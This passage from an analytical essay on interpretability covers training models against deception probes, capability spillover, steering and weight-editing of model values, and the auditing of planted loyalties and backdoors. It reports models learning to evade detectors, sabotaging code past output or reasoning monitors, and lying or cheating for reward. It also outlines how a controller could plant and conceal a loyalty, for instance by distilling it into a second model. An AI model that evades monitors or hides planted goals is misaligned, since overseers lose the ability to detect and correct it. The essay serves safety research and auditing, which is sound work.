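The frozen copy probably doesn't fully explain Goodfire's success, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and their models learned to evade it through the wording of their answers. A more important difference may be what else the reward encouraged. Cundy and Gleave's models got more reward by lying and Wong's by cheating, so the detector was working against the rest of the reward. Goodfire's set-up gave Gemma no extra reward for making things up.

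Another of Wong's experiments fits this explanation. The model wrote short biographies and earned points for including many facts, which encouraged it to invent some. A probe for hallucinations didn't help at first, and an improved way of using it helped only slightly. The probe had caught 68% of hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those the model later produced. This also suggests the probe was weak, which complicates the comparison with Goodfire.

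*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites similar research on the chain of thought, which found that models' reasoning became less informative when a penalty on the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the final answer. If the same is true of activations, Goodfire's method is safest where the model gains little by misbehaving. Developers most want a deception detector where ordinary training rewards deception, which is also where the pressure to evade it would be strongest.

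### The dispute about Goodfire

Goodfire's plans drew criticism in early 2026, partly because the company had just raised $150 million and some critics expected it to sell the technique to the largest AI developers. Bronson Schoen made the main technical objection in a comment on Nanda's post. If developers train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its chain of thought and then its internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have no way left to check whether it is really gone.

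Schoen was also concerned that companies would probably assume a technique they find useful does no harm until somebody showed otherwise. Schoen thinks this already happened with the chain of thought, which some companies trained on before anyone had established that doing so was safe.

Nanda replied that interpretability includes many techniques, so training might defeat a simple probe but leave more complex probes or activation oracles intact. Nanda also questioned why developers should be free to train on behaviour but not on internals, since both are imperfect signs of what developers want. Some aims may be easier to specify with internals, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching.

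Another reply was that interpretability hadn't yet proved itself as a test, so there was less to lose by training on it. This argument has weakened since February, because OpenAI now uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring and Anthropic has used internal tools in audits before release. It was never a strong reason to train on a tool that might later become a good test.

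Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run on every example, so a company might use sparse autoencoders there and reserve activation oracles and long-running AI agents for a thorough audit at the end. Goodfire concedes that the tools can't be completely independent if they all rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts. So far, activation oracles also give vague or invented answers too often to serve as the only remaining check.

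Some evidence suggests that training a model against one detector can also help it evade others. When Wong and colleagues trained against a language model that judged answers by reading them, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%, even though they came from different developers. These judges read text rather than activations, and stronger ones might have lost less accuracy. But an Anthropic experiment suggests that combining very different detectors can help. Its researchers trained a model to sabotage code, and the model learned to get past either a monitor of its output or a monitor of its reasoning, but couldn't use its reasoning to get past both at once.

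The two sides are closer on what companies should do now. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, two of Goodfire's leaders say their methods are immature and probably unsuitable for the most advanced models today. Nanda doesn't know whether such training would be good on balance, and expects companies to avoid it for now because it would complicate their systems. Some commenters, however, thought it would take only a few days to set up.

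### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test most of this directly. They would take models with known kinds of misbehaviour, such as those in AuditBench, and train them against one detection tool while keeping others in reserve. They would then measure how much less the models misbehave, and how much worse the reserved tools have become at catching the misbehaviour that remains. A control group would get the same training without the detector, because ordinary training also changes activations. The researchers would repeat the experiment for each of Nanda's four methods, and try training a new probe on each finished model.

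Both measurements matter, because training on a detector can be worthwhile even if it does some damage. In the earlier example, a company's test detected 70% of schemers, so a clean result cut the risk of scheming from 10% to 3.4%. Suppose the company also trains against a second detector that is too crude to be useful as a test. The table shows how many would-be schemers this training must make honest just to keep the risk after a clean result at 3.4%.

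| Share of remaining schemers the reserved test still detects | Share of would-be schemers that training must make honest |
|---|---|
| 70% (no damage) | 0% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 30% | 55% |
| 0% | 68% |

Any increase in honesty helps if training leaves the reserved test undamaged, but if training ruins the test completely, about two thirds of would-be schemers must become honest before the company is better off. The company must also know that the test has got worse, because if it still believes the 70% figure, it will have false assurance even when the training has lowered the risk.

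Most of the results so far come from models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment on larger ones. Cundy and Gleave expect size to have opposing effects, because lie detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

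## How much interpretability has improved AI capabilities

Several improvements to AI systems have followed discoveries about what happens inside a model. It is harder to show that the discoveries caused the improvements, and harder still to show that developers would not have made the same improvements soon anyway. Both matter for capability spillover, because a finding speeds up AI only if developers would have progressed more slowly without it.

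### Induction heads and Hyena

In 2023, when defenders of interpretability asked for one important advance that the research had led to, critics tended to name Hyena, an architecture meant to replace attention. Hyena drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads.

In the Ms Okafor example, the induction head relies on an attention head in an earlier layer, which records at the position of "Okafor" that the previous word was "Ms". When the model reaches "Ms" again, the induction head uses that record to find "Okafor". This works even for names the model has never seen, so it is a simple form of learning from context.

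The H3 team found that earlier alternatives to attention that used less compute did badly on two toy tasks, one modelled on induction heads and the other on recalling pairs of items, so they added components to fix this. Michael Poli and colleagues, some of whom had worked on H3, used similar recall tasks when they designed Hyena in 2023. Hyena combines long convolutions, which are weighted sums over the whole text, with gates, which use the text's content to control what gets through. They reported that Hyena matched a transformer (the standard architecture, built on attention) with 20% less training compute on passages of about 2,000 tokens. On 64,000 tokens, Hyena's replacement for attention ran 100 times as fast as attention.

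The designers clearly used the interpretability work, but they may not have needed it. DeepMind researchers had already tested a network on associative recall in 2014, and anyone trying to replace attention would probably have checked whether the replacement could look things up. Research on induction heads gave the designers a reason to think this ability was especially important for language, which may have saved them some time.

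Hyena did not displace attention. Later in 2023, Simran Arora, Poli and colleagues found that architectures of this kind predicted text worse than transformers, and that 82% of the gap came from associative recall, the ability the toy tasks were supposed to test. Hyena has been more successful in biology. Evo 2, a 2025 DNA model, uses a descendant of Hyena that also contains some attention. The related Mamba architecture, whose designers also used an induction task, has influenced language models more, and several companies now combine Mamba layers with attention layers.

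### Other improvements that followed work on internals

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that one could make a very long list of cases where interpretability has improved AI capabilities. Cause and effect are unusually clear in one of its examples. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what a leading image classifier had learned. Its first layer detected very coarse and very fine patterns but few in between, and its second layer contained artefacts because the filters moved across the image in steps that were too large. Zeiler and Fergus made the filters and the steps smaller, and the correct label was missing from the model's top five guesses 1.7 percentage points less often. Developers could also have found this change by trying several filter sizes.

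The essay also counts informal analysis as interpretability, which makes the list much longer. For example, researchers noticed that many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. A head's attention has to add up to 100%, so the first token seems to serve as an "attention sink", a place to put attention when nothing is relevant. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, give each head a way to attend to nothing, which OpenAI compared to attention sinks. This finding seems to have influenced the models' design, but OpenAI's description of them doesn't include a figure for how much the change helped.

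The Qwen team at Alibaba found a related improvement by trial and error, and studying the model's internals then helped explain it. In 2025 the team compared about 30 ways of adding gates to attention, picked the one that performed best, and then found that this method had largely removed the attention sinks.

Work on reasoning has reported larger gains. In October 2025 Constantin Venhoff and colleagues found steering vectors for reasoning steps such as checking an answer, and added them to the activations of models without reasoning training. Steering about 12% of tokens closed up to 91% of the performance gap between these models and ones with that training. But the method could not replace the training, because it used a trained reasoning model to decide when to steer. The result may still speed up AI indirectly. It suggests that models already have most of the skills before reasoning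 training, so companies could look for cheaper ways to bring them out.

Knowledge of internals can also help developers choose training data. Influence functions use a model's gradients to estimate how it would behave without a particular training example. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 robotics study that used them to remove harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Influence functions count as interpretability only in a broad sense, because they connect data to behaviour without describing the computation in between. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit that develops open models, described how Goodfire used its training tools to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples and test fixes that would keep the capability gains from the same training. This may let companies use training data they would otherwise have avoided.

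Goodfire's work on hallucinations saved much more. Its probes supplied the training rewards for about one ninetieth of the estimated cost of a language model with web search. This is a real gain, because a model that makes fewer false claims is more capable as well as safer. However, web search is an expensive baseline. A small language model that graded the claims without searching would also have been cheap, so the value of the probes depends on how much better they are than such a model.

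### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small Qwen model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Headlines in November 2026 announced that one AI had made another six times better at maths.

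Astra used a standard interpretability method. It could inspect the model's weights with code and run the model on 50 batches of examples. It noticed that the model often repeated itself until it ran out of space. According to *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026), Astra wrote four pairs of texts and measured which weights contributed to the looping. It found that two layers were adding a single direction to the residual stream, and subtracted that direction from their weights. People remove refusals from open models in much the same way, and Goedecke thinks a competent human researcher would have found the same fix.

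The score rose because the model could finish more of its answers. The share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%. With budgets of 10 and 25 batches, Astra's edits left more than 86% of answers unfinished, and the scores reached only 12.3% and 14.1%. On a small Google model that rarely loops, the best edit raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues say that fixing loops isn't the same as making a model better at maths.

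Users could also avoid most of the looping by turning off the model's long "thinking" mode, which is prone to loops according to Qwen's documentation. The mode is off by default, but Takehi and colleagues had turned it on. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports a replication by Jonathan Coletti, who ran both versions of the model with thinking mode on and off.

| MATH-500 score | Thinking on | Thinking off |
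|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited model | 50.2% | 43.6% |

With thinking on, the edit adds 42.8 percentage points. But turning thinking off gives most of that gain without any edit, and the edited model's best score is only 4.4 points above the unedited model's best. Another user ran the unedited model with thinking off and got between 44% and 52%, depending on how the answers were counted, so even the 4.4-point gain is uncertain.

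Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once at each budget and did not try cheaper ways of stopping the loops. The strongest run took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage. Franzen (2026) writes in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the experiment did not show that direct editing would consistently beat ordinary training on speed, cost or effectiveness.

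The result matters more as a sign of what AI agents can do. Astra diagnosed a fault in another model and repaired it with little human help. In another experiment, it edited a small network that was supposed to back a car up before jumping a ramp. The network had failed in all 256 attempts before the edit and succeeded in all 1,024 after it. As Maier notes, this was one edit on one task. But if agents can do this reliably, developers could investigate far more faults, and past spillover would be a poor guide to how much interpretability will improve capabilities in the future.

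Astra did worse on a task closer to safety, identifying which of two models was sycophantic (prone to flattering users or agreeing with them). It failed in all four attempts when it had only the models' weights. When it could also see attention patterns, it chose correctly in all three attempts, but guessing would produce that result one time in eight. This is very little evidence, though it fits the critics' expectation that performance problems will be easier to find and fix than problems with a model's character.

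### Studies of the field's influence

In 2024 Marius Mosbach and colleagues tried to measure how much interpretability research had influenced work on language technology. They analysed a citation network of more than 185,000 papers, surveyed 138 researchers and read 556 papers to see how they used interpretability findings. Other researchers often cited interpretability work and considered it important for progress, and many new methods drew heavily on it. But the most influential papers outside the field tended to cite its findings without relying on them.

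The network was built from conference papers published between 2018 and 2023, so it leaves out more recent work. It included studies of models' behaviour as well as their internals. Citations are also weak evidence of cause, because a designer may cite a finding to support a decision they had already made.

Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, use a stricter standard, under which an insight leads to an action only if people would not have taken that action without it. They think many papers lack rigorous comparisons with other approaches and that successful examples are a relatively small fraction of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to practical uses of interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew a complaint from at least one reviewer that they were not actionable enough.

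This makes the published successes less convincing, since some gains would probably shrink when compared with a good baseline, as Astra's did. But it is also a reason not to conclude too much from the field's modest record. Orgad and colleagues say that researchers get little reward for demonstrating practical value, so the record may partly reflect a lack of effort.

### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

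If interpretability can make models much better, AI companies should be willing to pay a lot for it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Goodfire while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer, so OpenAI may have wanted the technology mainly for safety. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. Cammarata's finding that most neurons have one main function, if correct, could help people design models as well as audit them.

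In November 2026 OpenAI announced a more limited arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The stated purpose doesn't include improving capabilities, though some spillover is likely.

The talks show that a leading developer thought interpretability might be worth billions of dollars, but not how the developer would have used it. Even a completed purchase would be weak evidence of how much interpretability had already improved AI capabilities, because a buyer also pays for the staff and for what they may discover later.

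### Estimating the spillover

A sound estimate would compare what happened with what developers would have achieved otherwise:

spillover = performance with the finding − performance with the best alternative available by then

In the Qwen experiment, the measured benefit of the edit depends heavily on the baseline. The same edit gains 42.8 points over one baseline and 4.4 over another.

To use such a gain in the break-even model, one also has to convert it into time. Suppose that other improvements to algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given quality every eight months. If every developer had adopted Hyena and saved 20%, that would have been worth

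8 × log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 2.6 months

of algorithmic progress. It would have brought dangerous systems forward by less than that, because developers also make progress by buying more hardware. And if they would have found an equally good design a year later without knowing about induction heads, the advantage would have lasted only a year. By the same measure, a tenfold saving would be worth about 27 months.

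Researchers could now use AI agents to measure part of the difference interpretability makes. They might ask 100 copies of an agent to improve a small model, each with the same compute budget. Half could inspect and edit the model's internals, while the other half could only train it, choose its data and change its settings. The second group could discover that turning off the thinking mode works nearly as well as editing the weights. The researchers would need to pick the models without knowing which method suited each one, and repeat the experiment on larger models.

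Such an experiment would not measure the effect of general theories that change what people try years later, as the work on induction heads may have done. To measure that effect, researchers would have to reconstruct how designers made their decisions, preferably from notes written at the time. They would also need records from AI companies, which have good reason to keep secret any discovery that cuts their training costs.

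The published record is consistent with interpretability having improved AI capabilities only slightly so far. None of these cases shows that it made the most capable models arrive even a few months sooner, though several show that it influenced how people build AI. How much companies have gained privately is unknown, as is how much they will gain once agents like Astra do the research.

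## How precisely a model's values can be edited, and whether outsiders can tell

Interpretability adds to a controller's power only if editing a model's internals can do something that prompts and ordinary training can't, such as change one value without disturbing others, or make a change that auditors are less likely to find.

### Three ways to edit a model

Suppose a developer thinks the coding assistant hides failed tests because it is too eager to please. Researchers could compute a steering vector for flattery from the activations at one layer:

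v = average activation on flattering replies − average activation on plain replies

While the assistant runs, a program adds this vector to its activation h at the same layer, with a chosen strength α:

new h = h + α·v

A positive α makes the assistant more flattering and a negative α makes it less so.

A second method removes the direction completely. If u is v divided by its own length, then

new h = h − (h·u)·u

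The dot product h·u measures how far h extends along the direction, and the subtraction brings that to zero.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. If activations average (4, 3) on flattering replies and (1, −1) on plain ones, then v is (3, 4), its length is 5, and u is (0.6, 0.8). On its next reply the assistant's activation is (5, 5), which extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units along u. Steering with α = −1 changes it to (2, 1), which extends 2 units along u. Removing the direction instead subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 5) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which extends 0 units along u.

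Both methods can have side effects. If the first number also reflects how patiently the assistant explains things, steering has cut its patience from 5 to 2 and removal has cut it to 0.8. Steering also shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not it needs shifting. A plain reply at (1, −1) would move to (−2, −5), far from anything in the examples, and the assistant might become rude or stop making sense. Removing the direction would move that reply only slightly, to (1.12, −0.84).

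The third method is a small change to the weights. A weight matrix W turns an input k into an output W·k. To make that one input produce a different result r, researchers can use

new W = W + (r − W·k)·kᵀ / (kᵀ·k)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly r. Inputs at right angles to k produce the same output as before, while inputs that resemble k change partly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a refined version of this to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

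### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated steering for character traits, using what they called persona vectors. A user describes a trait, such as sycophancy or a wish to harm people, in ordinary language, and software writes contrasting prompts, collects the answers and computes the vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the method as a way to monitor and adjust a model's character without retraining it.

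Persona vectors are also useful during training. The 2025 team fine-tuned small models on data that encouraged bad traits. The further a model's activations moved along a persona vector, the more strongly the finished model showed the trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Subtracting the vector afterwards suppressed the trait but tended to lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training also limited the trait and lowered the score less. When the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it, and developers remove the vector when training ends. A controller could presumably use the same method to stop a model from learning independence.

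Researchers have to choose the strength carefully, because a strong push ruins the model's writing. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set it as a fraction c of the average size μ of the activations at that layer:

new h = h + c·μ·u

This let them compare steering at different stages of training. In OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, some persona vectors could steer the model after only 0.22% of pretraining (the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text). The vector for evil reached its full effect early, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end.

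Researchers can also steer a model with a single autoencoder feature. When Anthropic amplified a feature for children's speech to three times its usual strength, Claude Haiku replied that it was five years old. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* describes "Golden Gate Claude", a version offered for 24 hours with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified. It brought up the bridge in response to almost any question. These demonstrations show that a feature affects behaviour, but someone who controlled a model and wanted to bias it without anyone noticing would need to make a much subtler change.

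Some traits also respond to steering much better than others. In tests described in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), two models showed some traits by default, could be steered towards others, and resisted the rest. Pairs of steerable traits sometimes interfered with each other, while the default traits stayed stable. A vector from a related model could sometimes produce a resisted trait when the standard recipe could not. According to *VSPO* (2026), results also depend heavily on how researchers build the vector and which layer they choose. The paper describes a way to steer a model during reinforcement learning so that the change ends up in the weights.

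### Prompts and fine-tuning as rivals

In most published comparisons, simpler methods do at least as well as interpretability-based ones. The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) measures how well a method makes a model work a given concept into its answers while still writing fluently and following instructions. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, averaged about 0.6, and sparse autoencoders averaged less than 0.2.

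Jørgensen and Hansen think in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that this was partly unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA. That is a large improvement, but LoRA had scored well below prompting.

Ordinary training can also change a model's character quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. The best methods greatly reduced the misbehaviour, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to long conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.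 All ten problems already had public benchmarks, but engineers working for a ruler could write a benchmark for loyalty to that ruler.

Fine-tuning can be quite precise as well. When Szablewski and colleagues trained their harmless quirks into models, the quirks appeared in unrelated contexts 0.14% of the time on average, and never more than 1%. When the models were instructed through the prompt instead, the rate was as high as 12.5%.

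A controller may not need to instruct a model to be loyal. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models from different companies and found that telling a model it reported to a particular executive tilted its recommendations towards that executive's personal interests, even with no instruction to favour anyone.

Steering has some practical advantages for a controller. Users have often coaxed chatbots into revealing their hidden prompts, but a steering vector contains no words to reveal. An operator can also turn it up for some users or topics and off for others, without training a new model each time. These advantages make secret control easier, but they don't let a controller change a model's values more deeply than fine-tuning does. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire hopes for "surgical edits" that fix problems robustly. If researchers achieve that, the comparison with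 fine-tuning could change a lot.

### Facts, habits and goals

How precise an edit can be depends on what the controller wants to change. Facts are the simplest case. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model should give the new location however people phrase the question, and its other answers should reflect the change, for example by suggesting that visitors to the tower might want to learn some Italian. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that edited models often fail to make such inferences, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than the editing methods they tested. In the same year, Peter Hase and colleagues found that knowing where a model stores a fact helped little in deciding which layer to edit. So for facts, understanding the model has helped editing less than one might expect.

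Steering and fine-tuning can both change many of a model's habits, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way, such as flattering users or mentioning submarines. A goal is harder to change because the model may pursue it by different means in different situations. A habit of praising the chief executive produces only praise, but an assistant with the goal of keeping the executive in power might withhold an email from the board and slow down an investigation without ever praising anyone.

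*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) gives some idea of how much harder it is to train more general behaviours. Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to declare its love for a politician whenever it saw a set phrase. It did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. They also trained the model to encourage extreme acts that would benefit the politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. This took about 60,000 conversations, many showing the model when to refuse, and it worked in about 70% of test cases.

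The training was selective. In 100 test conversations, the model never gave the same encouragement on behalf of a different politician, while a model trained without the examples of refusal did so in 19. But the loyalty was less reliable in conversations unlike the training data. When an AI agent that knew the whole scheme tried to trigger it, the three main models showed the behaviour in only 40% to 50% of attempts. Three other models, whose training data included a much larger amount of ordinary conversation alongside the loyalty examples, showed it in 3 of 300 audits.

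Even this loyalty is closer to a habit than to a goal, since the model doesn't look for ways to help the politician. The behaviours planted in AuditBench may also belong partly to a role, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to play a fictional AI called PRISM-4 and told it during the tests that it was PRISM-4. Anthropic notes that models can also drift out of their usual assistant character and behave in unsettling ways. If a controller had edited only that character, the edit might not hold when the model drifted out of it. None of these experiments gave a model a stable goal of its own, so nobody yet knows how precisely a controller could edit such a goal.

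### How far a change generalises

A loyal AI official would have to stay loyal in situations its makers did not foresee, but steering does not carry over to new situations very dependably. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the same steering vector could work well on some inputs and push the model's behavior in the wrong direction on others, and that steering failed for several concepts after reasonable changes to the prompt.

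Training sometimes generalises much better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

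These results are compatible with Lindsey's warning that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Teaching a model reasons can have broad effects, but developers can't yet predict which training will have them.

So a controller who wants to change a model's values broadly would probably do better to train it on reasons for the new values than to edit its activations. It is unclear whether a ruler could use this method to instil personal loyalty. Good reasons to be honest are easy to write, and a model has already read many of them, but good reasons to obey one person in everything are harder to find. A model that has learned to think carefully about ethics might also conclude that it should refuse. A ruler could still train for plain obedience and use interpretability to check whether the obedience had generalised.

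### Whether edits last

Value lock-in requires a value to survive later training and the replacement of one model by another. A steering vector works only while somebody keeps adding it, so the old behaviour returns if a new operator runs the same weights without it. A change to the weights is copied along with them, and further training may or may not undo it. For example, safety training failed to remove the triggered behaviour from the "sleeper agent" models.

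Moskvoretskii and colleagues took vectors for traits such as evil from early in OLMo-3's pretraining and found that they could still steer the finished model. The vectors worked even though the earliest ones overlapped only modestly with the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The model therefore seems to keep representing these traits in a recognisable way. But the result doesn't show that an edit to a trait would survive, because later training weakened some traits even though their vectors still worked. Training on sample conversations reduced impoliteness, and training on people's preferences between answers reduced evil and sycophancy.

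A successor trained from scratch inherits no weights from the old model, but a controller can still pass values on through training data. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 student models on conversations written by models with a quirk. They used a different base model for the student each time and aimed for each student to show the quirk about as often as its teacher. Nearly all the students remained coherent.

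Traits can also pass between models without anyone intending it. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports on research in which models trained on another model's output picked up its traits, including a fondness for owls and violent tendencies, although the training data never mentioned them. The original 2025 research found this effect only when both models started from the same base model, so it is a bigger concern for successive versions of one model than for a new one.

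Copying is imperfect, though, and lock-in would involve many generations. Suppose each new model has a 90% chance of keeping the value a ruler has chosen. The chance that it survives ten generations is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If engineers can inspect every new model and restore the value when it has drifted, and this raises the chance to 99% per generation, then the chance over ten generations is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

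Interpretability could therefore make lock-in much more likely even if engineers correct drift with ordinary fine-tuning, because they have to notice the drift first. Behavioural tests would catch some of it anyway, so interpretability contributes only by catching the rest. The calculation also assumes that the same people keep control of training.

### What auditors need to find a planted loyalty

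Lamerton and Roger gave auditors of their loyal models different amounts of information but no access to the models' internals. The auditors questioned the models directly, started answers for the models to complete, and tried three other techniques, collecting 30 responses for each technique and model. They found nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they also knew what kind of user triggered it but not which politician it served. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of responses from one model, and most techniques did worse.

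An auditor could test every plausible principal under every plausible condition, but the number of conversations needed grows quickly. Testing 50 principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 50,000 conversations. Even auditors who knew both the principal and the condition could make mistakes, because untampered models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

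Looking at the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random samples from each dataset were. When one sample in 32 was poisoned, Haiku gave its highest rating to three samples, one of which was poisoned. That is enough to start an investigation. But someone could hide a loyalty in data that looks innocent, much as models can pass on a fondness for owls through such data, and the auditors would then have to examine the model itself.

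Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether auditors could find a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger activates) from the weights alone. In the test, a customer who trusts one version of a small Gemma model receives an update from a supplier. If the update is backdoored, a trigger phrase makes the model write code that sends data to an internet address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script subtracts the old weights from the new ones and lists the words that the change affects most. One list showed that the update pushed the model toward "invalid" where it was about to write "test", which none of 22 clean updates did. An AI reviewer then compared the list with a short description of what the supplier was supposed to change.

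The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. If one update in a hundred had a backdoor, about 28% of the updates it flagged would actually have one, which is good enough for a first check. But it found none of the 48 backdoors that Bulut planted with LoRA, and it missed all 12 that changed a single character of the address. A short script without AI read the main lists about as well as the reviewer did.

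The same reviewer did better when it could use data on how the two models' word probabilities differed on six example tasks. The tasks didn't need to contain the trigger. This comparison uses the models' outputs, so it isn't an interpretability method in the usual sense.

| What the auditors could use | What somebody had planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Loyalty to a politician | Found in 0% of responses |
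| Conversation and the politician's name | The same loyalty | Found in 0% to 17% of responses |
| A sample of the training data | The same loyalty, in one example in 32 | One of the three most suspicious samples was poisoned |
| Old and new weights | Backdoor from full fine-tuning | Found in 40 of 47 models |
| Old and new weights | Backdoor from LoRA | Found in 0 of 48 models |
| Old and new models, run on example tasks | Backdoor from full fine-tuning | Found in 46 of 47 models |
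| Old and new models, run on example tasks | Backdoor from LoRA | Found in 41 of 48 models |

The rows for loyalties and backdoors aren't directly comparable, because changing an internet address is a much simpler behaviour than favouring a politician. Bulut also didn't test an attacker who knew about the method. Still, the table suggests that having an earlier version of the model helps auditors a great deal, whether or not they look inside the model.

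Switching off a backdoor without knowing the trigger is harder. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face are advertised as having had their refusals removed, and whoever removed them could have added a backdoor at the same time. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by steering. A direction taken from a well-known probe for sleeper agents worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but users wouldn't know the trigger. Multiple-choice tests could also miss the damage that steering did to a model's written answers, so a user might wrongly think a repair was harmless.

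To hide a planted value, a controller could also plant it in one model and then train a second model on the first model's answers. The student models that Szablewski and colleagues trained this way were especially hard to interpret. This kind of training is common in industry, so a controller could do it without arousing suspicion.

Bulut's method also assumes that the customer has a clean earlier version. This is reasonable when the suspect is a contractor who adapted someone else's model. If the suspect is the company that built the model, the loyalty may have been in the data from the start, and an auditor who compares two recent versions might find no difference between them. The auditor would need the training data and copies of the model from throughout its training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could trace traits through OLMo-3 because its developers publish such copies, but the companies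 with the most capable models don't publish theirs.

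## Whether interpretability findings change what developers release and delegate

The argument about false assurance depends on people acting on interpretability results. If companies release models or give them more authority because of clean results, better tools could lead to more delegation. If companies decide mostly on other grounds, the tools will do less harm and less good than either side expects. Much of the public evidence is in system cards, the reports developers publish with new models to describe how they tested them.

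### Internal evidence about Claude, from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.2

Neel Nanda begins the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with a 2025 steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment cast doubt on the model's perfect score for alignment, but Anthropic still released the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a full argument about the risk of sabotage, in which a model tampers on its own initiative with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. The report rates the risk "very low but not negligible" for three main reasons: similar models had shown no dangerous goals in wide use, an assessment of this model had found none, and the model probably couldn't have hidden such goals. Anthropic considered none of these reasons sufficient alone.

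Interpretability contributed mainly to the second reason. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the question from those alone, and compared the situation to neuroscience, which can't rule out that a person is lying. Anthropic instead relied heavily on the model's weaknesses. For example, when testers told the model to complete a hidden side task while a monitor read its reasoning, the model succeeded unnoticed only 18% of the time.

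Anthropic also ran most of the tests its argument depended on twice, with and without steering the model away from the belief that it was being tested. If the steered model had behaved much worse, that would have seriously weakened the argument. So internal evidence could have counted heavily against the release, even though it could do little to justify the release.

Two months later, interpretability researchers helped decide whether Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, which the company described as a striking leap over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card, staff could not use it in agentic tools until specialists in alignment, interpretability and security had spent 24 hours testing it. The specialists ran about 12 assessments in parallel and found no sign of coherent misaligned goals.

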